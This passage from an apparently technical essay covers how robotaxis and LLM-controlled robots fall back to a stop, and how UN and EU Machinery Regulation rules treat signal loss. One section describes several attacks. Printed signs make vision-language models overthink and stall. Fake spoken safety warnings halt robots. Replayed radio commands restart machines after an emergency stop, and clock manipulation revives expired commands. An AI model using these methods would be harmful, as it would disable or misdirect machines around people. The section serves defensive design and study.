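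Waymo's cars could still drive and were waiting for permission, but in Wuhan the passenger's screen showed a message that the driving system itself had malfunctioned. If it had, the cars may have been unable to pull over safely, and braking in the lane may have been their best remaining option. A separate, simpler system could in principle steer a car to the roadside after such a failure, but it would need its own sensors and a reliable way to tell that the lane beside the car was clear. The cause has not been published, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a system like this would have helped in Wuhan.

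Waymo had a much smaller stoppage on 4 July 2026. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen cars stood in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks for so long that some ran out of battery power. A waiting robotaxi uses far less energy than a hovering drone, but it can also end up unable to move.

### What the car must establish before it moves

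Before pulling over, a car needs positive answers to several questions.

- Is anyone underneath the car, touching it or close to its wheels?
- Do the steering, brakes and sensors still work well enough for the move?
- Where is the car, and is there a free place within reach where it may stop?
- Will the path to that place stay clear until the car arrives?
- Is the new place safer than the present one, including for passengers who get out and for emergency vehicles?

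The Cruise car's answer to the first question was wrong, and its error about its own position made its answer to the third unreliable too. It treated detecting no one as evidence that the space was clear. That is a poor assumption after a collision, because the impact can put someone where the sensors cannot see them.

If injuring someone by moving and being hit by another vehicle while stopped are about equally bad, the car should move only when the first is less likely than the second. As a rough example, if a car standing on a quiet street for a few minutes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit, it would need more than 99.99% confidence that moving was safe. On a fast ring road, where the chance of being hit might be 1 in 100, it would need only more than 99%.

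These probabilities are invented, and real outcomes are seldom equally bad, but the comparison shows why one rule cannot suit both roads and why the Cruise car should have stayed stopped. A pedestrian was missing after an impact, so p was far too high to justify moving on a city street, while q was very small over the ten seconds a remote operator would have needed.

The comparison leaves out the harm that a stationary car does to others. The ambulance that waited 40 minutes may never have touched the Waymo car, in which case q would not count the delay to its patient. This harm grows as the car waits, while p can fall as the car and its operators gather information. Waiting is therefore nearly always worthwhile for a short time but rarely without a limit.

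A robotaxi that has touched a person, or had an impact whose cause it cannot identify, should stay still until a human has confirmed that the area around and beneath it is clear. No timeout should start it moving. If the car has touched nothing and is only waiting for advice, the request should expire, and the car should then move to the nearest place it can verify is suitable. If it cannot verify one, it has to stay where it is, turn on its hazard lights and call for someone to come.

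A robotaxi is still responsible for what happens around it after it stops. In simulation, pedestrians often walked into Iqbal's stopped robot, and on a ring road a lorry may run into a stopped robotaxi.

### What the UN rules leave open

The UN's vehicle regulation forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. It passed identical requirements in two votes, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because two international agreements with partly different members cover vehicle rules. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all backed them, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

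Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, already covers automated lane keeping, a narrower function.

The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal". They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where it should stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance. Under the proposal, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

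Manufacturers can therefore choose either to stop in the lane or to pull over. The guidance adds no requirements, and a UN working party was due to consider a full draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains that the regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. A manufacturer could use that argument to justify different responses for a quiet street and a ring road, which a fixed rule would make difficult. The quality of the choice then depends heavily on how closely an assessor questions it. The assessor could start by asking what the car does if it loses track of a pedestrian just before an impact, and what happens if every car in the fleet requests help in the same minute.

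The draft's reporting requirements are weaker. In April 2026, SAE commented that the draft required a report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place, a term the text did not define. The draft also did not require a report of conflicts on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A collision like Cruise's would presumably be reportable on other grounds. Stoppages like Waymo's might fall under a separate provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic, but a single robotaxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road could count as a successful fallback and go unreported. Requiring reports of every stop of more than two minutes in a live lane, and every movement after a collision, would give regulators the data to compare the dangers of stopping and moving.

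## Attacks that delay the model or trigger the stop

A power cut stopped Waymo's cars by accident, but a person can also stop a machine on purpose, and command expiry can make this easier because it turns a late answer from the model into a stop. Someone who slows the model down can no longer make a robot drive blind for as long as the delay lasts, but can make it stand still. That is an improvement for a delivery robot in a wide corridor, but with a drone low on battery or a car on a fast road, the stop may be what the attacker wants.

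### Signs that make a model reason for longer

Han, Wu and Chen (*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, 2026) slowed vision-language models by placing readable text in the camera's view. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so each extra token of reasoning adds delay. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found a strong linear relationship between the length of the reasoning and the time taken in driving models that reason before they act.

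The texts that delay the model pose a problem that conflicts with the scene. The model tries to reconcile the two, corrects itself repeatedly and decides late. A long text on an unrelated everyday subject changed the average response time by at most 4%, so length alone does not explain the delay.

Han and colleagues developed four texts using Gemma3-27B and tested them on that model and two others. Each model had to give a one-sentence driving decision for each of 3,000 road photographs. The researchers also printed a text on an A3 sheet and placed it about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle.

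| Model | Slowdown on photographs, by text | Slowdown with printed sign | Added delay, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 times | 4.74 times | 29.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.81–3.11 times | 2.06 times | 69.5 s |
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25–6.96 times | 2.03 times | 36.7 s |

The averages depend heavily on the scene. On a subset of 100 photographs, one text slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, but no text exceeded a factor of 6.96 over the full set. The printed sign is weaker evidence because the researchers tested it in one office and repeated each measurement only three times. The vehicle was stationary throughout, so the effect on a moving robot has to be calculated.

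In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the picture contained harmless text and 47.7 seconds when it contained attack text. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s and its current command expires ten seconds after the camera takes the picture. As in the Project Fetch calculation, the brakes take hold after 0.1 seconds and slow the robot at 2 m/s².

| | Blind distance, answer after 8.2 s | Blind distance, answer after 47.7 s |
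|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 8.2 m | 47.7 m |
| Command expires after 10 s | 8.2 m | 10.35 m, then about 37 s at standstill |

Command expiry reduces the blind distance added by the attack from almost 40 metres to about two. But if the robot accepts the late answer, it starts moving again based on a picture 47.7 seconds old. If it rejects pictures more than ten seconds old, as the gate for wheeled robots would with that setting, it takes another picture of the same sign and waits again. It could stay there until someone removed the sign.

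A longer limit does little to help, because the robot must then move more slowly to stay safe. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) recommends making a command valid for slightly longer than the system's total delay, but an attacker can change that delay. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot arm, instead sets the maximum image age from the clearance, the speed and the measured braking. With five metres clear, a half-metre margin and the same brakes, a robot that accepts images up to 8.2 seconds old can move at about 0.53 m/s. To accept images up to 47.7 seconds old, it would have to slow to 0.09 m/s. The designer should therefore set the limit for normal delays and accept that an attack will cause stops.

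### Cutting the reasoning short

Han and colleagues proposed, but did not test, limits on the time and number of tokens a model may use. When the model approaches a limit, the harness would end the model's reasoning, request a partial answer or switch to a smaller model that only chooses an action.

In the example, the model generated about 15 tokens a second. A ten-second budget would allow roughly 150 tokens, enough for the ordinary answer of 115 tokens but not for the 714-token answer produced under attack. If the smaller model then needed two seconds to produce the fallback answer, the robot's current command would have to last at least 12 seconds from the time of the picture, or it would expire before that answer arrived.

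The budget would also have cut off a 177-token answer that the model gave when a text merely asked it to reason carefully. Iqbal's simulations showed that some scenes need careful reasoning. An attacker could therefore use up the budget to make the robot rely on its less accurate fallback model. It would be safer to let that model choose only between stopping and continuing slowly along a path that another program has checked.

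A token limit doesn't protect against delays from a slow network, so the harness also needs a time limit. The robot still needs to expire commands itself in case the harness freezes.

Han and colleagues also suggest detecting an attack from the start of the answer. Their score for the first 32 tokens, which took about three seconds to generate, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time. This probably overstates how well a monitor would work, because the sample included only the candidates with the highest and lowest scores, not the ambiguous ones in between. An attacker could also look for texts that produce an innocent-looking start.

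### Spoken warnings that halt the robot

An attacker can also stop a robot without slowing its model. Steinberg and Gal studied short spoken phrases that sound like safety warnings in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026). The robot's speech recognition turns the phrases into text. The model cannot tell whether they came from a colleague or a loudspeaker, and it stops the robot.

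Steinberg and Gal tested four models with a simulated home robot that could choose among 25 actions. When used alone, the most effective phrases stopped the robot in 38% to 74% of trials, depending on the model. Using three different phrases raised this to between 79% and 98%, whereas repeating one phrase had no consistent effect. They suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, which would be reasonable if the warnings were independent.

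These figures are for a well-chosen attack. Across all 15 phrases and all the prompts tested, the models stopped in only 2% to 14% of trials. Warnings about faults that a camera cannot see tended to work better than warnings about visible hazards, presumably because the model could check the picture for a visible hazard.

The researchers then tried six defensive prompts. One told the model to treat all audio as unreliable:

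| Model | Stops without the defence | Stops with it | All disruption with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 10% | 98% |

Disruption includes false alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning without continuing the task. Qwen rarely stopped under this prompt, but it acknowledged the warning in 88% of trials and made no progress. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it.

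That is fair for Qwen but too strong for Gemini, whose total disruption fell from 77% to 5% in single decisions. In four-turn conversations, Gemini's disruption rate with the defence was still 31%. Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of Qwen's 98% to the attack, which implies that the defensive prompt stalled Qwen in about two-thirds of trials even without the attack.

More seriously, all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, so a prompt that makes a robot ignore false warnings can evidently make it ignore real ones too.

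### A stop from the model and a stop from a timer

When a model decides to stop the machine because of a warning, its answer arrives on time, so no command expires, the heartbeat continues, and the log shows a valid stop command. A timer, by contrast, stops the machine when messages are late, whatever they contain. For example, the controller of a Franka robot arm exchanges data with an outside computer every millisecond. According to *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive* (2026), the controller discards a late command and holds the last acceleration, and after 20 consecutive discards it ends the session with a communication error. About 20 ms of delay is therefore enough to stop the arm, whether an attacker or an overloaded computer causes it.

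A stop chosen by the model and a stop triggered by a timer look alike to someone watching the machine. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, counts an attack as a latency attack only if a study measures or targets extra computation, delay, energy use or missed deadlines. It treats a robot that refuses to act as a separate problem. Staff need to check whether the hazard exists after a stop chosen by the model, and find the cause of the delay after a timer stop.

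If a model keeps acknowledging warnings, as Qwen did, without sending a movement command, the last movement command expires and a timer stops the robot, even though every reply was prompt. If the harness repeats the last movement command instead, the robot keeps driving while the model acknowledges warnings. A heartbeat that depends on finished decisions, as suggested for Spot, would not detect either case, so the harness would also have to check whether the decisions advance the task. Since a robot may have good reason to wait, the harness should respond to a lack of progress by calling a person, not by cutting the power.

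### Old commands that the machine accepts

Timers also depend on the machine recognising old messages. The security company Trend Micro (2019) examined radio remote controls for industrial machinery and found that they had weak cryptography or none, and lacked rolling codes, which change with every message. Its researchers recorded commands and replayed them later. CyberScoop reports that in one test they switched a machine on after its operator had sent an emergency stop.

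A digital signature alone would not stop an attacker from replaying a recorded command, because the recorded signature is still genuine. *SecureTime* (2017), a paper on synchronising clocks, recommends numbering messages in increasing order and accepting only numbers higher than the last. This also rejects a message that arrives after a newer one, which suits motion commands. The signature must cover the number. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) describes a surgical robot, the Raven II, that always obeyed the packet with the higher number, so an attacker's packets could take precedence over the surgeon's.

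A receiver can't detect a delayed command from its sequence number alone, or a repeated one from its expiry time alone. Suppose an operator sends a robot forward at 1 m/s with a command that expires at 10 s, then stops it at 4 s. The first command is still valid at 5 s, so if an attacker replays it then, the robot can drive another five metres before it starts to brake. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) identifies replay within the validity period as a remaining risk for messages between vehicles.

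| Problem | Signature | Increasing number | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forges a command | Rejects it | Accepts it if the number is high enough | Accepts it if the time looks recent |
| Someone repeats a recent command | Accepts it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Someone holds back the newest command | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it once it is too old |
| The model answers from an old image | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it only if the time counts from the image |

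The expiry check is only as reliable as the robot's clock. If an attacker sets the clock back a minute, commands that expired during that minute become valid again. If the attacker sets it forward, the robot rejects every new command and stops. A monotonic clock, which only counts upwards and which network time cannot reset, avoids both problems but may return to zero when the robot restarts. *Zephyron* therefore pairs such a clock with an identifier for each session.

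The robot also has to keep a record of what it has accepted. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) warn in *AuthGuard-R* that if the robot restores an older copy of its records after a crash, a completed mission may look new. The records need storage that a restart cannot roll back.

A variant of the method from the ghost-command thread is simpler for a robot that sends images to a model. The robot attaches an unpredictable number, rather than its clock time, to each image, and the signed command must include that number. The robot accepts each number only once and looks up when it sent the matching image.

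Existing protocols may leave gaps that a designer has to close. MAVLink, a protocol for communicating with drones, rejects signed messages that are more than one minute behind the receiver's clock, according to its *Message Signing (Authentication)*. One minute is far too long for a command expiry. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot accepts unsigned heartbeats on every link even when signing is active. If a failsafe counts any heartbeat as proof of a connection, someone else's heartbeats could hide the loss of the real connection.

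### Who may start the robot, and who may stop it

Chepuri and Srivastava's system checks who has the authority to change a robot's task. The operator signs a mission that sets an expiry time and lists the permitted actions, objects and places. The robot labels each piece of information with its source, so words on a sign or speech from a microphone can inform the model but cannot alter the mission. A separate program checks physical safety. In 240 attack trials with two models, the models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the system rejected every resulting action. These results are preliminary, and the trials used no robot or full simulator.

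Such a check would stop a sign from sending the robot to the wrong room, but the sign could still slow the model down. Chepuri and Srivastava state that their guarantees do not cover denial of service. They also count false emergencies that halt a robot as attacks. These are harder to deal with, because a robot that obeyed only authenticated stop requests would ignore a visitor shouting that someone was trapped.

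The model also cannot authenticate the speaker itself. When Steinberg and Gal told the models to obey only registered voices, the average rate of stops fell only from 68% to 58%, because the models received only a transcript. The speech-recognition system would have to verify the speaker before passing on the text.

It is reasonable to require authentication to start or change a movement but let anyone request a stop, although the robot will then sometimes stop for a false warning. An unverified voice could make the robot slow down and check with other sensors, while a physical button stops it immediately.

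The button and the robot's protective sensors should work without the model. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks of this kind but did not test them. With an independent stop, a designer can make the model less responsive to speech without removing the only protection. Attackers can also target the button. In Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, repeated emergency-stop messages kept a machine out of service indefinitely. A wired button avoids that radio link. A wireless button needs authenticated, numbered messages, like the Siemens system's safety messages. Even with these, anyone who jams the signal can stop a machine that correctly halts when the link fails.

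### Restarting after repeated stops

A robot that resumes after every expiry may move a few metres at a time all day in front of a sign that delays its model, surprising people nearby whenever it sets off. A harness could instead lock the robot after, say, three timer stops in ten minutes and call a person. But then an attacker could disable the robot until somebody arrives by causing three delays in that time, and one sign could disable every robot that passes it.

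Before locking, the harness could have an ordinary navigation program drive the robot slowly back to a waiting place, if the route is clear and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. This gets the robot out of the way and helps identify the cause of the delay. If the model responds at its normal speed once the sign is out of view, the scene is a more likely cause than the network.

The restart should cancel every command sent before the stop. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025), which covers uncrewed military vehicles, describes a system that limits the number of retries after a connection loses synchronisation and then has both ends establish a new shared state. If a robot also starts a new session and rejects commands from the old one, a recorded start command like the one in the Trend Micro test no longer works.

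After an emergency stop, a person should inspect the machine and reset it on site. Stops commanded by the model need a different follow-up, because staff who have responded to many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch off the microphone. If staff recorded which warnings were false and where they occurred, they could look for the source without disabling the alarm.

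## What European machinery law requires when the signal stops

European Union law requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop when its signal fails. The rule is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Annex III lists the safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, and section 3.3.3 covers travelling. Its fourth paragraph requires remote-controlled machinery to have devices for "stopping operation automatically and immediately" in four situations. The last, point (d), is "if no validation signal is detected within a specified time".

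The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces Directive 2006/42/EC, which has the same rule in section 3.3.3 of its Annex I. A correction in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, as a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. The European Union amended the Regulation in July 2026 to prepare new requirements for AI, but did not change the signal rule or the January date.

The Regulation covers warehouse robots, robot arms and legged robots sold for use in factories. It excludes road vehicles approved under EU vehicle law, so it would not apply to the Corolla in DrivingBench or to robotaxis. The UN vehicle rules matter more for those. The Regulation also excludes aircraft where aviation law covers the same safety requirements, and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

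A robot that lacks only the software for its particular application still counts as machinery. A company that later connects a language model to a finished robot may take on the manufacturer's obligations. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", which includes any change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a hazard requiring new protective devices and altered safety controls.

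### What the rule leaves to the designer

The Regulation gives no figure for the time limit. The manufacturer has to assess the machine's risks, and the limit presumably follows from that assessment. The wording alone would allow half a second, three seconds or even the ten days of Unitree's continuous mode, since each is a specified time. But the general duty to prevent hazardous situations rules out ten days.

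Under section 1.2.1 of the Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A language model therefore should not be able to lengthen a timeout that people's safety depends on. A machine covered by the Regulation could still let a model choose how long its commands last, as DrivingBench did, but only up to a maximum that the manufacturer had justified.

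Neither the Regulation's general definitions nor those for mobile machinery explain what a validation signal is. It could be a heartbeat, a valid movement command or a signal that an operator is still holding down a switch.

The law also leaves some choice in how the machine stops. Section 3.3.3 exempts travelling from section 1.2.4, the general section on stopping, which normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, or to monitor the stop if the power stays on. A mobile robot may therefore stop travelling and keep its motors powered, as in a category 2 stop. If the robot has an arm, the arm's movements must still meet section 1.2.4.

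The machine must also be able to stop and stay still with every load and on every surface and slope that the manufacturer allows. Under section 1.3.9, a stopped part must not drift in a way that presents a risk. A wheeled robot whose motors coast when a command expires would therefore probably not comply if its manufacturer allowed it on ramps.

### A heartbeat from a server whose model is silent

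Suppose a language model on a server drives a warehouse robot. The server sends the robot a heartbeat five times a second and repeats the model's last command. If the model stalls, the robot still detects a signal within the specified time, so it keeps following an old command, like the wheeled robots described earlier.

Whether the heartbeat satisfies point (d) is open to interpretation. The European Commission is preparing a new official guide, and its expert group on machinery approved the first four chapters in November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, those chapters cover cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines, so they do not settle the question. Because the rule comes from the old Directive, a designer should also consult the Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC*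 (2024). The Commission's guides help with interpretation but are not legally binding.

On a literal reading, the heartbeat is enough, because it is a signal and the robot detects it in time. The rule lists loss of control by the driver separately, which suggests that point (d) is only about the link. The opposing argument is that a validation signal has to validate something, and a signal that a server sends automatically shows only that the server is running, not that anyone or anything is still controlling the robot.

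The other points in the list may require a stop even if the heartbeat satisfies point (d). The table gives possible readings of all four points.

| Situation in section 3.3.3 | Person with a remote control | Language model on a server |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The driver loses control | The operator drops the handset | The model stalls, if the person who set the task counts as the driver |
| (b) The machine receives a stop signal | The operator presses stop | The model or a person sends a stop command |
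| (c) The machine detects a fault in a safety-related part | A brake sensor fails | A brake sensor fails, or the model stalls and the robot relies on it for safety |
| (d) No validation signal arrives in time | The handset's battery runs out | The server or network fails, and perhaps also when the model stalls |

A model can't be the driver, because the Regulation defines a driver as a kind of operator and an operator as a "person or persons". If the driver is the person who gave the model its task, that person has arguably lost control once the model stops responding, and point (a) then requires a stop. If nobody is the driver, the robot looks more like autonomous mobile machinery, which must perform its safety functions itself.

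The rules for manual controls also count against relying on the heartbeat. Under section 3.3.1, a control that can cause dangerous movement must normally return to neutral as soon as the operator releases it. Releasing such a joystick ends the movement command, so the validation signal only has to guard against failure of the link. If a server repeats the model's last command, the movement command no longer ends when the model stops issuing it.

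The heartbeat therefore probably meets the literal wording of point (d), but the robot as a whole probably does not comply. Section 1.2.1 requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and it would be hard to argue that a robot meets this requirement if it keeps driving after its model has stalled. A designer can avoid the dispute by giving the model's command its own expiry time, as the gate for wheeled robots does.

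The law also restricts how a machine may restart when the model's delayed response arrives. Under section 1.2.3, a machine may normally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode it may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Under section 1.2.6, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its network connection returns. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a robot that restarted on a command based on an image taken before the stop.

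### Machines without a driver

The old Directive assumed that every mobile machine had a driver, who might ride on it, walk beside it or guide it remotely. The new Regulation adds a category for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines with a mode in which they ensure all their essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator.

Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. A steering failure must not affect the machine's safety. The instructions must describe the areas where it is meant to travel and work, and its danger zones.

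Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person, the supervisor, receive information and alerts remotely. The only actions the supervisor may take through it are stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.

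A language model cannot be the supervisor, because the Regulation defines the supervisor as a person. It also cannot use the supervisory function to steer the machine through its normal work, because that function allows only a few actions. The model would have to be part of the ordinary control system, with a separate supervisory function for a person.

Section 3.2.4 ends with what amounts to a second rule on signal loss, which is that the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is not active. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, since the Regulation calls the function "non permanent surveillance". But if the link to the supervisor fails, the function is arguably no longer active and the machine has to stop, even if the model's commands are still arriving. The section gives no time limit for this, so the designer has to set a second timeout for the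 supervisor's link.

The section also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. It requires the machine to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, but sets no deadline for the supervisor's response. A warehouse could therefore face a backlog of requests like the one Waymo had in San Francisco. The manufacturer's risk assessment would have to cover this risk.

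### When machine learning performs the safety function

The Regulation is stricter about systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, meaning a function that protects against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. The manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law.

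A language model performs a safety function if the robot relies on it to notice people and stop for them, but not if it only chooses the route while a laser scanner and an ordinary timer stop the robot. The learned monitor suggested earlier for humanoids would also perform a safety function. A learned walking policy might too, if the robot needs it in order to stop without falling.

It is less clear whether a model counts as "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training. Its behaviour came from machine learning, but it does not keep learning while the robot works. The new guide's chapter on AI safety functions could settle this, but IBF Solutions reports that the guide's editors have not yet agreed on a draft.

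When a system is built into a machine, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, recommends that the notified body assess only that system under this procedure, not the complete machine. An assessor could therefore approve a learned person detector without checking under the same procedure whether the brakes are strong enough. The manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the whole machine.

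The Regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For a robot controlled by a language model, a useful record would include the age of the image used to generate each command and the reason for each stop.

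Under the July 2026 amendment, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, with a level of protection consistent with the EU's AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Regulation starts to apply. A manufacturer that designs a learned safety function for January 2027 should therefore expect to revisit it.

### "Immediately" on two legs

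"Immediately" most reasonably means that the machine must begin to stop without further delay and finish as quickly as it safely can, since no moving machine can stop in zero time. The Regulation has almost the same requirement for emergency stops, which must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". But that phrase is in section 1.2.4, which does not apply to travelling, so a manufacturer can use it only as an indication of what the law intends.

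Section 1.3.1 requires a machine to be stable enough to avoid falling or moving uncontrollably, which for a walking humanoid favours a controlled stop over simply cutting the power. The Unitree G1 in the Siemens tests took up to a second to reach a balanced standstill, which seems compatible with "immediately" if the robot cannot safely stop faster.

The manufacturer would still have to deal with the fail-passive gap. Section 3.3.3 requires a separate emergency device for stopping "where safety so requires", in case the main device fails or loses its energy supply. A humanoid has no obvious equivalent that would keep it upright. Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet an objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This would probably mean placing a fence or light curtain far enough away that a falling robot could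 not hit anyone.

### A vehicle on a level crossing

The Regulation covers a remote-controlled transporter that crosses a factory's railway siding, but not a car on a public level crossing. Suppose the transporter is 6 m long and moves at 2 m/s, and the danger zone around the track is 5 m wide. Once its front enters the zone, the transporter has to travel 11 m to clear it, which takes 5.5 seconds.

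If the signal fails one second after the front of the transporter enters the zone and the time limit is 0.5 seconds, the transporter starts to brake 3 m into the zone. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another metre, so it stops across the track. This complies with section 3.3.3, but section 1.2.6 requires that losing a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and stopping in front of a train is hazardous.

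Section 3.3.3 makes no exception for a machine to drive clear before stopping. However, the Regulation does not require the same time limit everywhere, so the designer can set a longer one for the crossing. The transporter could wait at the edge of the zone for a fresh signal, then cross with a six-second limit. Even if no further signal arrived, it would travel 12 m before braking and so clear the track. Elsewhere on the site it would return to the shorter limit.

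This does not help with the other situations in the list. If the transporter receives a stop signal or detects a fault on the track, it must stop without any such allowance. If the machine is autonomous and the link still works, a supervisor could then move it to a safe position. Connecting the crossing to the railway's signals would be safer, because no train could approach until the transporter had left. The Regulation favours this kind of solution, because it requires manufacturers to design out hazards where possible before adding protective measures.

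### What standards can add

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards for details that the law leaves open. For driverless industrial trucks, the international standard is ISO 3691-4. If a machine follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited for the Regulation, the law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. This can make a particular braking system or time limit much easier to justify.

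In April 2026, the Commission was still working on its first decision to cite standards under the new Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026). A manufacturer of driverless trucks should therefore check which edition of ISO 3691-4, if any, the Commission has cited, and which requirements that edition covers. The new official guide may not help with this. IBF Solutions reports a suggestion that the guide should leave out standards for particular kinds of machine because the references would be hard to keep up to date.

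ISO 3691-4 does not cover the humanoid, because it excludes robots that balance actively. No standard can remove a requirement from the Regulation. A designer who wants a transporter to drive clear of the track after losing its signal should explain in the technical file why the chosen time limit and the crossing's other protections make that safer than stopping immediately.
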